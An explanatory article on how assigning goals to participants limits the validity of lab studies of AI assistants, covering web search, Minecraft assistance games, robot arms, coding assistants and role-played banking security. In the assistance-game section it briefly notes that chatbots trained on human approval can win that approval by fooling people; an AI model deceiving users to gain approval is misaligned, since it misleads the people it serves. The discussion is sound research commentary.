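# Validity problems in lab studies of AI assistants when experimenters assign the goals

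## What does it mean for an experimenter to assign the goal?

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that helps a person do something they want done. To find out whether an assistant helps, researchers recruit people, have them use it and measure the result. In most of these studies, the researchers also decide what the participants are trying to do. A goal that the experimenter gives a participant is an *assigned goal*, and one that the participant already had or chose freely is an *own goal*. Long before chatbots, researchers who tested search engines and library catalogues were arguing about whether findings about assigned goals hold for own goals.

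When an experimenter assigns the goal, participants cannot change what they are looking for and will not have to use what they find. Someone who wants a leather jacket for herself starts with a rough idea, probably brown and not too expensive. She sees a suede one and likes it better. She learns what good leather costs and raises her limit, or decides that her old coat will do for another winter. A participant told to find a man's brown leather jacket, size medium, for under $200 types more or less those words, opens the first result that fits and reports it.

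Russell and Grimes describe a Google experiment from the fall of 2005 in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*. The 401 participants searched the web from their usual computers, mostly at home. When asked to search for something that genuinely interested them, they wrote down goals like "find a leather jacket". One assigned task was to find a man's watch for under $200 to give as a gift.

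The watch example differs from the jacket example in two ways. The watch is described more precisely, and the wish for it is not the searcher's own. *Goal ownership* refers only to the second difference, whether the aim is the participant's own. Two people can have exactly the same aim, one because he wants the thing and the other because an experimenter assigned it. If a study compares participants' own vague goals with precise assigned ones, it changes both features at once, and its results can't show which one mattered.

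An assigned goal is not unnatural in itself. Russell and Grimes point out that people often get assigned tasks at work and at school. A clerk whose boss sends him out for a watch also has an assigned goal, but he differs from a study participant in that his boss will look at the watch.

### Four things an experimenter can supply

An experimenter who assigns a goal may supply up to four things: the aim, a reason for having it, a test of success and a stopping point. One of the Google tasks included all four. Participants had to imagine that they had recently moved (the reason) and find the nearest branch of a certain grocery chain, given a zip code (the aim). Only one street address was correct (the test), and finding it ended the task (the stopping point). The wording also supplied most of the search terms. When people choose their own searches, they decide all of this themselves, and Russell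 and Grimes suggest that they may work out what would satisfy them only as they search.

An experimenter can assign some of the four without the others. Borlund (2003), in *The IIR evaluation model*, recommends giving people a reason and leaving much of the aim to them. She does this with a short "cover story". In one, the participant will soon graduate and be looking for a job in industry, and would like to know about employment patterns and what qualifications employers want. Participants decide for themselves what to search for and judge each document by whether it helps in that situation. The experimenter may add a suggested search, but 71% of Borlund's participants said having one made no difference. She also reports that people treated needs formed this way much like their real ones, which is hard to reconcile with what Russell and Grimes found.

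Experimenters can use money to replace a participant's own reason for pursuing a goal. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer exam questions with a chatbot's help and paid them five dollars for finishing, plus ten cents for each correct answer. They wanted to imitate a person who has a question and wants it answered. The bonus gives participants a reason to get the answer right, but not the reason to care about it afterwards that someone who really wanted to know would have.

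### Degrees of assignment

In some studies of AI assistants, the experimenter fixes the user's goal completely, and in others the experimenter never learns what it is. Five points along this range are useful to distinguish.

The *fixed target with a known answer* is at one end of the range. The 396 questions in *ChatBench*, for example, come from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models, and each has a correct option. The target can also be something to build. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), people built houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, copying a target house that they could see and the assistant could not. The score is an edit distance, the smallest number of blocks that one would have to place or break to turn the current structure into the target.

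The next degree is a *role in a written scenario*. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical cases to act out. One began, "You are playing the part of a 20-year-old male patient", and then described a sudden and very severe headache on a night out at the cinema, the patient's degree course and his medical history. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Playing a role is harder than pursuing a fixed target, because participants have to decide what the patient would think worth mentioning without feeling his symptoms.

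With a *set topic and personal content*, the experimenter chooses the kind of task and the participant supplies the details. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use commercial AI agents, which are assistants that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer by themselves. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday to a destination they chose, make slides on a topic they chose, and find the best use of $2,000 for their own development. The researchers picked tasks with some emotional weight so that participants would have real preferences about the results. They told participants that the slides should be ones they would be willing to present.

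Participants may also do *their own tasks under assigned conditions*. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real work on public software projects they regularly contributed to. The researchers then decided, task by task, whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers finished each task to their own satisfaction and submitted it to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues discuss, programmers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass automatic tests visible to them. People in both studies wrote code with an AI tool, but in the earlier one the experimenter set both the goal and the test of success.

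The last option is *free use*, where researchers only record what people do. This captures the most natural behaviour, but He and Yilmaz note in *User Behaviour and Task Characteristics* that a search engine's log does not contain the task behind the searches, so analysts have to make strong assumptions to connect the two.

| Degree | Example | Aim | Reason | Test of success | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
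| Fixed target | Chang and colleagues | Experimenter's question | Small bonus per right answer | Answer key | Participant's choice, after at least one message |
| Role in a scenario | Bean and colleagues | Experimenter's: judge these symptoms | The patient's situation | Doctors' answers | Participant's choice, after at least one exchange |
| Set topic, personal content | Shome and colleagues | Kind of task from the experimenter, content from the participant | Partly the participant's | Participant's judgement | A 20-minute session |
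| Own task, assigned conditions | Becker and colleagues | Participant's | Participant's, plus $150 an hour | Participant and project reviewers | When the participant and reviewers are satisfied |
| Free use | He and Yilmaz | User's | User's | User's | User's |

The line between assigned goals and people's own goals is not sharp. When Google asked people to think of something they would like to search for, some may have already had a question and others may have made one up on the spot. Both count here as people's own goals because Google did not choose the target, but the second kind is surely a weaker example.

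### Why researchers assign goals

The main attraction of assigning the goal is that the experimenter can know the right answer. The many collections of real chatbot conversations are hard to mark because, as Chang and colleagues note, they lack the user's true intent and an agreed label for whether the conversation went well. Researchers therefore often ask another language model to judge them. Once the experimenter has chosen the question, marking becomes trivial. In the medical study, three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed unanimously on the best course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions. There is no comparable answer key for a question such as how best to use $2,000.

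Assigned goals also make trials comparable. If one group asks a chatbot about headaches and another asks about tax, any difference between the groups may arise only because tax is harder. Borlund gives every participant the same cover stories so that results can be compared across people and systems. Assigning the questions also let Chang and colleagues compare the person alone, the model alone and the two together on the same questions.

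Comparability in turn increases statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Suppose that every trial pairs a new person with a new task, and that the time taken varies with the person (variance P), with the task (variance T) and for all other reasons (variance E). If these sources of variation are independent and each of two groups has *n* trials, the difference between the group averages has variance 2(P + T + E)/*n*. If everyone does the same task, T drops out. Where tasks account for half of the total variance, the experimenter then needs only half as many trials for the same precision. Researchers who let people bring their own tasks need another way to gain this precision. Becker and colleagues had developers forecast how long each task would take before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed, and used the forecasts to correct for difficulty.

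However, an experimenter who removes T from the formula also stops learning about it. A project at UNC Chapel Hill that collected the tasks used in search experiments notes that findings may be valid for one set of tasks without anyone knowing which other tasks they apply to.

Finally, assigning a goal can protect participants from harm. Bean and colleagues used written cases for this reason. In their transcripts, two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second answer could have been fatal to a real patient. The researchers acknowledge that the written cases lacked the urgency and stress of real illness, and they recommend moving towards more realistic tests once assistants do well on written cases.

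### Assigning goals and assigning people

Experimenters also use "assign" to mean random assignment, in which chance decides which participants or tasks get which treatment. This need not involve giving anybody a goal. The difference is clearest in Becker and colleagues' study, where a simulated coin flip decided whether developers could use AI on each task, but the tasks were their own. Bean and colleagues both randomised treatments and gave participants goals, since chance decided who got which chatbot and which patient to play.

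Sometimes the goal is itself what chance hands out. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. A random draw put each person in one of three groups: one talked about anything they liked, one got a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and one got a daily impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped technology. It would be a poor objection to this study that the topics were not the participants' idea, because the effect of being given a topic is part of what it measures. (It would be a fair objection to anyone who used the result to predict what happens to people who bring up personal matters unprompted.)

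An experiment can even randomly assign who writes the goal. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) did this to study ownership of New Year goals. It recruited 470 people in the United States and had all of them write a reflection on the past year. In half the design, people then wrote three personal goals themselves. In the other half, a language model drafted three goals from each person's reflection and the person retyped them word for word, so the AI wrote the goals, as an experimenter usually would.

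### Four kinds of validity

Validity is how well a study supports the conclusions people draw from it, and random assignment and goal assignment affect different kinds of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments on what AI does for its users, takes three of the four terms below from older work on experimental design.

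*Internal validity* is the degree to which a difference between groups comes from what the experimenter varied. Random assignment is meant to protect it. In the medical study, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned who got a chatbot, but the comparison could still have been skewed if far more people had quit partway through in one group than in the others. They found that 101 people left after the treatment phase began, between 20 and 30 from each of the four groups, which is about what chance would produce.

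*External validity* is how far a finding holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) tests AI help for analysts who interview clients about what a piece of software should do. It used simulated business goals drawn from the annual reports that listed American companies file with the regulator. The paper acknowledges that these goals may not represent those of private firms, charities or governments, and that participants may be less familiar with them than a company's staff are with their own company's goals.

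*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Some field studies of AI coding tools measure productivity by lines of code or completed submissions. Becker and colleagues object that an assistant can raise both without anyone getting more done, by writing wordier code or encouraging people to split their work into smaller pieces. A study with this fault can be flawlessly randomised and still measure the wrong thing.

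*Ecological validity* is how well a study's tasks and conditions represent those to which its conclusions are applied. The term has competing definitions, and the 2026 guidelines don't treat it as a separate principle, but count short artificial tasks as a threat to external validity. Chang and colleagues apply the term to their own study. They had to tell people which question to answer, and they concede that people with their own motives might behave differently. They also doubted whether people ordinarily try a question alone before turning to a chatbot, so they ran the experiment both with and without that step.

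External validity, which is whether a result holds in other settings, is easily confused with ecological validity, which is how closely a study resembles real life. A result from an artificial laboratory task may generalize widely, and a realistic office setting doesn't guarantee that a result will hold outside that office. Researchers disagree about how closely a study must resemble real life for people to learn anything from it.

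### What "alignment" means here

Here, an assistant is aligned with a person to the extent that it acts to achieve what that person wants. This is a narrow sense of "alignment", which people also use to mean other things, including obedience to instructions and conformity with the values of a whole society.

The definition presupposes that the person wants something. This is true by construction in the *assistance game*, the formal model behind the Minecraft study. A person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity, θ, that only the person knows at the start. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, θ is the target house, which the computer picks at random before the first move and which stays the same to the end. The person in the model cannot be half-hearted about θ, because θ determines what counts as good for both players.

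A human participant, by contrast, may come to care about the house and want it built, or may mostly want to finish, collect the fee and leave. In the lab, an assistant that served either want would do much the same thing, because finishing the house is the quickest way to leave, so the score can't show which want the assistant served.

People's own goals do not always meet the condition either. The woman looking for a jacket has not yet decided, on the first page of results, between leather and suede, or between $200 and $300. An assistant acting for her would have to help her decide, and at that point no one could score its work against θ because θ is not yet complete.

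## How do experiments test whether an assistant can help with a goal it cannot see?

To test whether an assistant can infer what someone wants, researchers need a person with a definite goal and an assistant that doesn't know it. The assistance game is a mathematical model of this situation. An experimenter can reproduce it almost exactly by assigning a participant a goal and hiding it from the assistant.

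### The game step by step

Laidlaw and colleagues' version starts with a *state*, *s*, which is everything about the world that matters to the task. In Minecraft, that means the block at each location, where the players are and what they are carrying. The person and the assistant each have a set of possible actions, such as moving, placing a block or breaking one. At each step, the person chooses an action *a*ᴴ, the assistant chooses *a*ᴿ, and the world moves to a new state.

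The *reward parameters*, θ, are the hidden goal, such as the target house in Minecraft or perhaps a set of tests that code should pass. After each step, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). Developers usually train chatbots on people's approval, which a chatbot can sometimes win by fooling people. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ instead, so an assistant that talked someone into accepting the wrong house would still get a low reward.

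A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The human policy, π(*a* | *s*, θ), gives the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s* when the goal is θ. The assistant can learn about θ from the person's actions because they depend on it. For example, someone whose plan has a stone roof is more likely to put stone there than someone whose plan has a wooden one. The assistant can't see θ, so its policy depends on the history of the game so far. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of rewards, in which a discount factor, γ, can make later rewards count for less.

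Finding the best pair of policies is very hard, so researchers tend to fix the human policy first. They build a program that acts roughly like a person, called a *human model*, and then look for the assistant that works best with it.

Each game begins with a random draw of θ and the starting state from a probability distribution, *p*(*s*₁, θ). In a laboratory, the experimenter makes this draw and shows the result to the participant, so the experiment fits the mathematics very well. Outside the laboratory, nobody makes the draw, and people come to want a stone roof for many reasons. They may not have thought about the roof when they start on the walls.

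### Sixteen people and their blueprints

Most earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as which gemstones to collect. The Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations with ten types of block. The reward for a step is the drop in edit distance, *d*(*s*, θ) − *d*(*s*′, θ), where *s*′ is the state after the step. Suppose a house is 50 actions from completion. A correct block brings the distance down to 49 and earns +1. A wrong block raises it to 51 and earns −1, because somebody will have to break it again. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, but its text makes clear that correct actions earn +1.)

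An assistant that knows nothing about the plan can easily do more harm than good. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with a standard trial-and-error method, it ended up building little or nothing because most of its early blocks were wrong. In their own method, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to compare possible actions. Working with a simulated person, the resulting assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179.

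The researchers then tested the assistant with 16 real people. They gave each person a different house to build, from a set not used in the assistant's training. Participants could see the house as a translucent blueprint laid over the game. After one practice build, each participant built the same house four more times: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an experienced Minecraft player as assistant, and with a baseline assistant. The order varied from person to person. The baseline had learned to predict what human builders do and then to imitate a human assistant, much as chatbots learn to imitate answers that people have written. Nobody told the participants which assistant they had. Each participant received a $20 gift card.

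Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the baseline and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They liked that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other misplaced ones.

This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed plan from a stranger's actions and save that stranger some work. But each participant had already built the house once before the first measured round, and four times before the last. People rarely know what they want that exactly. Varying the order makes the comparison between assistants fair, but we still can't tell how either assistant would have done with someone who was still designing the house.

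The houses are based on an earlier collection of Minecraft buildings, and Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones to fit the grid. The original builders could make any house they liked and presumably decided some things as they went along, but participants in the assistance study received houses in which every block was already decided.

### Assigned goals in the training data

The human models were also based on data from people with assigned goals. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, with an experienced player helping in half the sessions and the person building alone in the rest. The builders again saw blueprints of randomly drawn houses, and those building alone were told to work quickly and efficiently.

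The researchers tried several ways of turning these recordings into a human model. Programs that simply pursued the goal as well as they could were poor substitutes for people. One had finished 79% of the house after three minutes, when real people had finished 25%. The best models imitated the recordings and also did some planning. The one the researchers chose had finished 26% after three minutes and 91% after twenty, compared with 25% and 95% for real people.

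The assistant learned to interpret people who were copying a plan as fast as they could. A person designing a house might put up a block to see how it looks and then take it down. Someone with a blueprint has no reason to do that, so an assistant trained on such people may mistake a trial block for part of the plan. The test with 16 participants was unlikely to expose this problem, because they were copying too.

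Researchers who train language-model assistants can assign goals without recruiting anybody. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting written descriptions of tasks, giving each to a language model that plays the user, and having another model judge whether the assistant completed the task. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have since built something close to the first two parts. Their assistant decides whether to act on an ambiguous request or ask a question first by estimating how much the answer would improve the result and subtracting a penalty for asking. One test uses 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible meanings, and gives the language model playing the user one of these meanings as its θ. In another test, which involved planning household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to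 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant that other researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked only about a fifth as many questions.

A simulated user of this kind always has an answer, because the researchers wrote the intent into its instructions. A real person who is asked which plates she wants on the table may not have thought about it. The question is then worth less than the assistant calculated, or perhaps more if it gets her thinking. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) divides knowledge in the same way, starting each conversation with a request and some further requirements that only the user knows.

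### Five things that assignment makes true

When an experimenter draws a goal θ and shows it to a participant, five things are true without anyone having to check. The goal exists before the work starts, it stays the same until the end, and the participant knows what it is. It is also among the goals the assistant can consider, and the score measures it correctly. Any of these can be false when the goal is the person's own.

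Someone building a house for herself may have decided only that it will have two storeys. Like the woman looking for a jacket, she does not yet have a complete goal, so she has no particular roof in mind for the assistant to infer.

A person's goal may change while she works. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, the assistant builds the walls too tall, the person breaks a single block, and the assistant lowers the rest of the wall. This is clever if the blueprint shows low walls. But if she had just decided to put a window there, lowering the rest would destroy parts of the wall she wanted to keep.

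The person being helped may not know her goal well enough to act on it consistently. Participants with a blueprint can look up where any block goes. Without one, people often find out what they dislike only when they see it. Theorists leave little room for this. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who learn over many interactions, but the person is still the "informed agent", who observes something that the assistant cannot.

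The assistant may be unable to consider a person's goal, or may assign it too low a probability. The test houses were new to the AssistanceZero assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. A person free to choose a goal might want to build something other than a house, such as a bridge.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a wrong initial belief about a person's goal can make an assistant fail even when there are only two possible goals. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to make one of two shapes. After two blocks, the first shape needs the next block at the side, while for the second shape the side and the top are equally good. The robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, assuming that the person acts as if building alone. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot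 starts out only 25% confident of this. Placing the block at the side raises its confidence only to 40%. Whenever the robot starts below one third, it ends up below one half and completes the wrong shape, whatever the person does.

This happens in fewer than a third of games if the robot's starting beliefs match how often people want each shape, but it could happen in every game if they don't. An experimenter can ensure a match by drawing training and test goals from the same source, but nobody knows the distribution of people's own goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects people to choose informative moves. In their example, that robot can recover from a bad starting belief if the true shape is one of the two.

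Finally, *the score may be wrong*. Participants in the Minecraft study had to match a blueprint, so counting the differences from the blueprint is correct by definition. Suppose instead that the woman wants a doorway two blocks high in her wall. If the assistant leaves it out, the edit distance is 2, because someone has to break two blocks. If the assistant puts it one block too far left, the distance is 4, because someone also has to fill the wrong gap. The misplaced doorway therefore scores as twice as bad as a missing one, and she would almost certainly disagree.

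### Robot arms on a tabletop

Engineers face the same problem with robot arms for people who have trouble using their own arms. Steering a robot arm with a joystick is slow, so in *shared control*, also called shared autonomy, the computer predicts what the person is reaching for and adds some movement toward it. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a study with 25 participants, fixed the possible target objects and the outline of each task in advance so that software could calculate all the performance measures from the logs.

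Researchers know that real users change their minds. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm that signals its guess about the user's goal through how stiff or sluggish it feels to steer. Twelve people used the arm to pick up pieces of stationery from a desk. In a "goal-switching" condition, they started towards one object and ended with another. In an "indecisive" condition, they went towards one object, then another, then back to the first. An audio prompt told them to switch whenever the robot reached an invisible line above the desk.

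The prompt was useful because it made the movements comparable. Ordinary shared control did not reduce disagreement between the person's commands and the robot's, and in the indecisive condition it produced more disagreement than no assistance. The new method reduced it. But participants in the indecisive condition always had a definite target, heading for one object until they heard a sound and then for another. Someone who is really undecided may slow down, drift between the objects or stop, and the robot would have to interpret those movements as well. The result shows that the method copes with an abrupt change between known targets. Chen and colleagues had also trained the robot in advance to reach each of the three objects, so no change of mind could take a participant outside its set of goals.

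In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 17 participants who were new to the system saw a photograph of how a table should look at the end and had seven minutes to make it look that way with a robot's help. They had to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and place a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two different cups. The robot could not see the photograph. Participants gave it spoken commands in their own words and took over with a joystick at difficult moments, such as grasping or letting go. They had to turn the picture into instructions themselves, but the experimenters had already decided where each object should go.

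With this system, participants completed 91% of the five subtasks on average, compared with 96% using only the joystick and 14% when the robot worked from spoken commands alone. The system was slightly slower than the joystick, but participants were actively controlling it for 56.5% of the time. They rated it easier to use and less work, but lower on trust and on an item called "Wanted", which presumably asked whether the robot did what they wanted. Everyone was reproducing the same picture, so this difference probably reflects how the robot went about the task. People can evidently have preferences about the method even when someone else has chosen the result, and counting completed subtasks doesn't measure those preferences. Song and colleagues point out that all their participants were able-bodied, although the system is meant for people with motor impairments.

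Most shared-control systems choose from a fixed list of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, by Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), instead uses a language model to keep proposing new goals from a description of the scene. After the person opens an oven, for example, the list might include putting food in it. Once the robot is more than 80% confident in a goal, it contributes a tenth of the movement. If the person's steering fits none of the proposed goals, the robot stops helping and leaves the person in control. This design addresses two of the five problems, since the goal can change and the designers don't need to list every possibility in advance.

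In the experiment, however, the goals were open-ended only for the robot. The researchers designed three tabletop scenes and the tasks in them, and 12 participants carried out those tasks. Nobody told the robot what the tasks were. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the new method, and in the scene for which the robot had no prepared skills, everybody succeeded by the third attempt. Fu and colleagues reported how often the robot guessed the goal correctly, which would have been hard to do without knowing the goal. The study can't show how often a language model would propose the right goal for someone who came to the table with her own.

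Participants given a little freedom may not use it. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), people wearing a robotic hand had seven minutes to do five tasks in any order, but most followed the order in the demonstration video.

Other researchers have tested robots in users' homes. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), the robot worked with the user's own household objects. Shared control saved the most time on tasks that involved driving through several rooms, which a tabletop study could not have shown. But a realistic setting doesn't ensure that users choose their own goals, since an experimenter can still ask someone to fetch a cup in her own kitchen.

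### An assistant that does not guess the goal

If guessing users' goals causes so much trouble, an assistant might do better not to guess. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a programming assistant to increase the user's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much the user's next actions affect what happens later. A programmer typing a predictable line has little empowerment at that moment, so the assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

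To train the assistant, the researchers took the beginning of a program and, from the text that followed, kept the longest continuation that was likely enough under a language model, meaning that its negative log probability stayed below a threshold, η. The assistant learned to suggest only that continuation. The language model received the code so far but not the problem the program was meant to solve, so the procedure did not use θ.

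Ellis and colleagues randomly assigned each of 18 people one of two programming problems, with test cases to check the answer. One was to simulate a player walking around a grid with squares of lava, and the other was to simulate a keyboard with some unusual keys. Participants first worked alone for up to 25 minutes. They then spent up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the new assistant, and the other was an ordinary one limited to short suggestions.

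In all, 78% of participants said they would enjoy using the new assistant more in practice. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. Its suggestions seemed more relevant to 61% of participants, but that majority could easily have been due to chance.

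These results support the claim that programmers like an assistant that stops at the right point. They are weaker evidence about empowerment, which should matter most to people who could still take their program in several directions. Each participant had one specified result to reach and had usually worked towards it for a good while before the first assistant appeared. The training programs were similar, since they were a language model's attempts at 4,138 problems from a programming competition site. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments used competition problems and that real code often differs in style and difficulty. Programmers writing real code may also still be deciding what the program should do.

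## Do people act differently on assigned tasks and on their own?

The studies of house building, robot arms and programming assigned everybody a goal, so they can't show what the same people would have done with goals of their own. Russell and Grimes compared assigned and self-chosen tasks in web search. People spent almost twice as long on their own searches as on assigned ones, but typed fewer queries.

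### Longer searches, fewer queries

Participants in Russell and Grimes's study had two weeks to complete a list of search tasks and typically finished in one sitting of about an hour. A small program showed each task in a window beside the browser and recorded every search and page until the participant clicked a button to mark the task finished. One of the five tasks was a search of the participant's own, and the other four were assigned searches for local information, a product, an image and recent news. Russell and Grimes dropped the news searches because people who moved to a dedicated news service behaved very differently from everyone else. That left 399 sessions on participants' own tasks and 1,188 on assigned tasks, or about one and three per person.

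| Average per session | Own tasks | Assigned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Unique queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Related queries | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

A unique query is one the person has not already typed in that session. A related query shares at least one word with an earlier query.

The median session lasted 182 seconds on people's own tasks and 97 seconds on assigned ones, so a few very long sessions don't explain the difference in time. The gap was still clear after Russell and Grimes took logarithms, which reduces the influence of such sessions. Their test treated each session as if it came from a different person, but with a gap this large that hardly matters.

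The difference in queries is less widespread. The median was one unique query for both kinds of task, but the averages differ because people kept trying new words in a minority of assigned sessions. People entered more than two related queries in 8.8% of assigned sessions and 4.3% of sessions for their own tasks.

Average time divided by average unique queries was about 211 seconds per query on people's own tasks and 84 on assigned ones. People evidently spent the extra time on what the search had found. On their own tasks, they more often returned to a results page they had already seen and tried another link.

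Russell and Grimes concluded from the session logs that people were more engaged in their own tasks. Someone who wants a jacket will look for a good one rather than accept any plausible answer, as someone taking a paid test may do. They also suggest that people define their own tasks more loosely than an experimenter does, so deciding what would satisfy them as they searched would have taken time.

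These explanations predict different results for vague assigned tasks, such as "find a leather jacket". If engagement is the reason, people should hurry through them about as fast as through precise ones. If loose wording is the reason, people should take about as long as they do on their own tasks. Google didn't include a vague assigned task.

Russell and Grimes were puzzled that people spent longer on their own tasks but typed fewer queries. They suggest three possible explanations. People may understand their own tasks more clearly, although this seems to conflict with the idea that such tasks are loosely defined. They may be unable to think of other words to try. Or they may search once to reach a promising site and then browse until they recognise what they want, which Russell and Grimes had seen in field studies but had not yet measured.

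### The topic changed too

The same people did both kinds of task on the same computers, so neither the setting nor the choice of participants can explain the differences. But the tasks also differed in subject matter. For their own task, people could search the web for anything that interested them, while for the assigned tasks they had to find things like the address of a grocery store. Nobody matched the two sets for topic or difficulty, so goal ownership is confounded with content, and either could have produced the differences.

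Task content affects these measures. Among the tasks the experimenter assigned, image searches took 132 seconds on average, product searches 152 and local searches 178. Participants' own tasks took 109 seconds longer than the local searches, more than twice the range among the assigned categories. A difference in topic would therefore have to be quite large to explain the whole gap. But finding a street address and reading about a favourite band might well take such different amounts of time, whoever chose the tasks.

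The finding that people made more unique queries on assigned tasks is shakier. Assigned product searches took about as many unique queries as people's own tasks, so much of the excess must come from local and image searches. The counting rules may have added to it. Participants had to start at the search engine's home page, and Russell and Grimes counted the same words typed into a different search service as another unique query. Someone who looked for a picture with an ordinary web search and then typed the same words into image search would presumably have been counted as making two unique queries. People looking for something of their own on the web had less reason to switch.

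People may also have needed fewer queries on their own tasks because they picked subjects they already knew something about. Before each of these tasks, but not before assigned ones, Google required them to write down what they were looking for and what they hoped to do with it. Putting a goal into words might well help someone find a good query the first time.

Matching tasks more closely would help, but similar descriptions aren't enough. A study by He and Yilmaz recorded people's ordinary browsing for five days and had them label it with the tasks they were doing. Participants then rated some of these tasks for importance, urgency, difficulty and other characteristics. Tasks with similar descriptions could get very different ratings. An experimenter could instead assign one participant's own task to another participant, which would at least keep the topic the same.

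He and Yilmaz also found that 41% of tasks involved no query to a major search engine. For example, people went straight to a site they knew or followed links. Google's participants had to search even on their own tasks, so the experiment covers only part of what people do online for themselves.

Russell and Grimes recommend including participants' own tasks in any study of whole search sessions and keeping assigned tasks for testing particular features. This is sensible advice, even though the experiment doesn't show that people searched longer *because* the goals were their own. Short, precise questions are a poor guide to how long people will spend on a search they chose, so a researcher who wants to know that should let participants choose their own searches.

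### Other people's passwords

Security researchers can't ethically expose people to real thieves, so they often ask participants to play someone else and protect that person's password. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people playing a role are as careful as people using their own accounts.

Researchers recruited 67 customers of one bank, nearly all students, and gave them the same five tasks on the bank's website. Twenty-eight logged in to their own accounts. Another 19 played a doctor catching up on banking errands on a Sunday afternoon, using a test account and a sheet of login details. The other 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions added that he wanted to keep his password out of the wrong hands. The researchers assigned people to groups in rotation as they arrived.

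During the last three tasks, the researchers made the site look less and less safe. They began by removing the browser's signs of an encrypted connection. Next they put a maintenance notice in place of the picture each customer had chosen as a way to recognise the real site. Finally, a full-page warning advised people to close the site. The connection was secure throughout. At each step, the researchers recorded who still entered the password.

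| Warning sign | Playing a role | Playing a role, with security mentioned | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption signs missing | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Picture missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Warning page | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The totals shrink because Schechter and colleagues left out people whose actions they could not confirm.

People using their own accounts were more careful at the warning page. Schechter and colleagues conclude that role-playing makes people significantly less careful, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. They scored people by how many warning signs it took for them to withhold the password. The most direct comparison is between the own-account group and the group that simply played a role, and that difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.184). The difference was significant when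 they pooled both role-playing groups (P = 0.037), but that result depends on the people whose instructions mentioned security, who were unexpectedly the least careful. This may have been chance, though Schechter and colleagues also suggest that the longer instructions may have strengthened the effect of playing a role.

Three of the people missing from the results had used their own accounts and said they had entered their passwords at the warning page, but the researchers' software had no record of it. The own-account figure rises from 36% to 44% if they did enter them and falls to 32% if they didn't. A few role-players also forgot their instructions and logged in to their own accounts, but the researchers still counted them as role-players, which probably made the groups look more alike than they were.

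Unlike the Google experiment, this one held the content of the tasks constant, but it did not vary who chose the goals. Even participants using their own accounts had assigned goals. In one task, participants had to report whether the day of the month on their last bank statement was odd or even, and surely nobody in any group cared about the answer. Participants using their own accounts did, unlike the role-players, have something of their own to lose. They also knew the account better, because they had chosen the missing picture themselves, while the role-players had only seen it on a sheet of paper. Some of their extra caution may have come from that familiarity.

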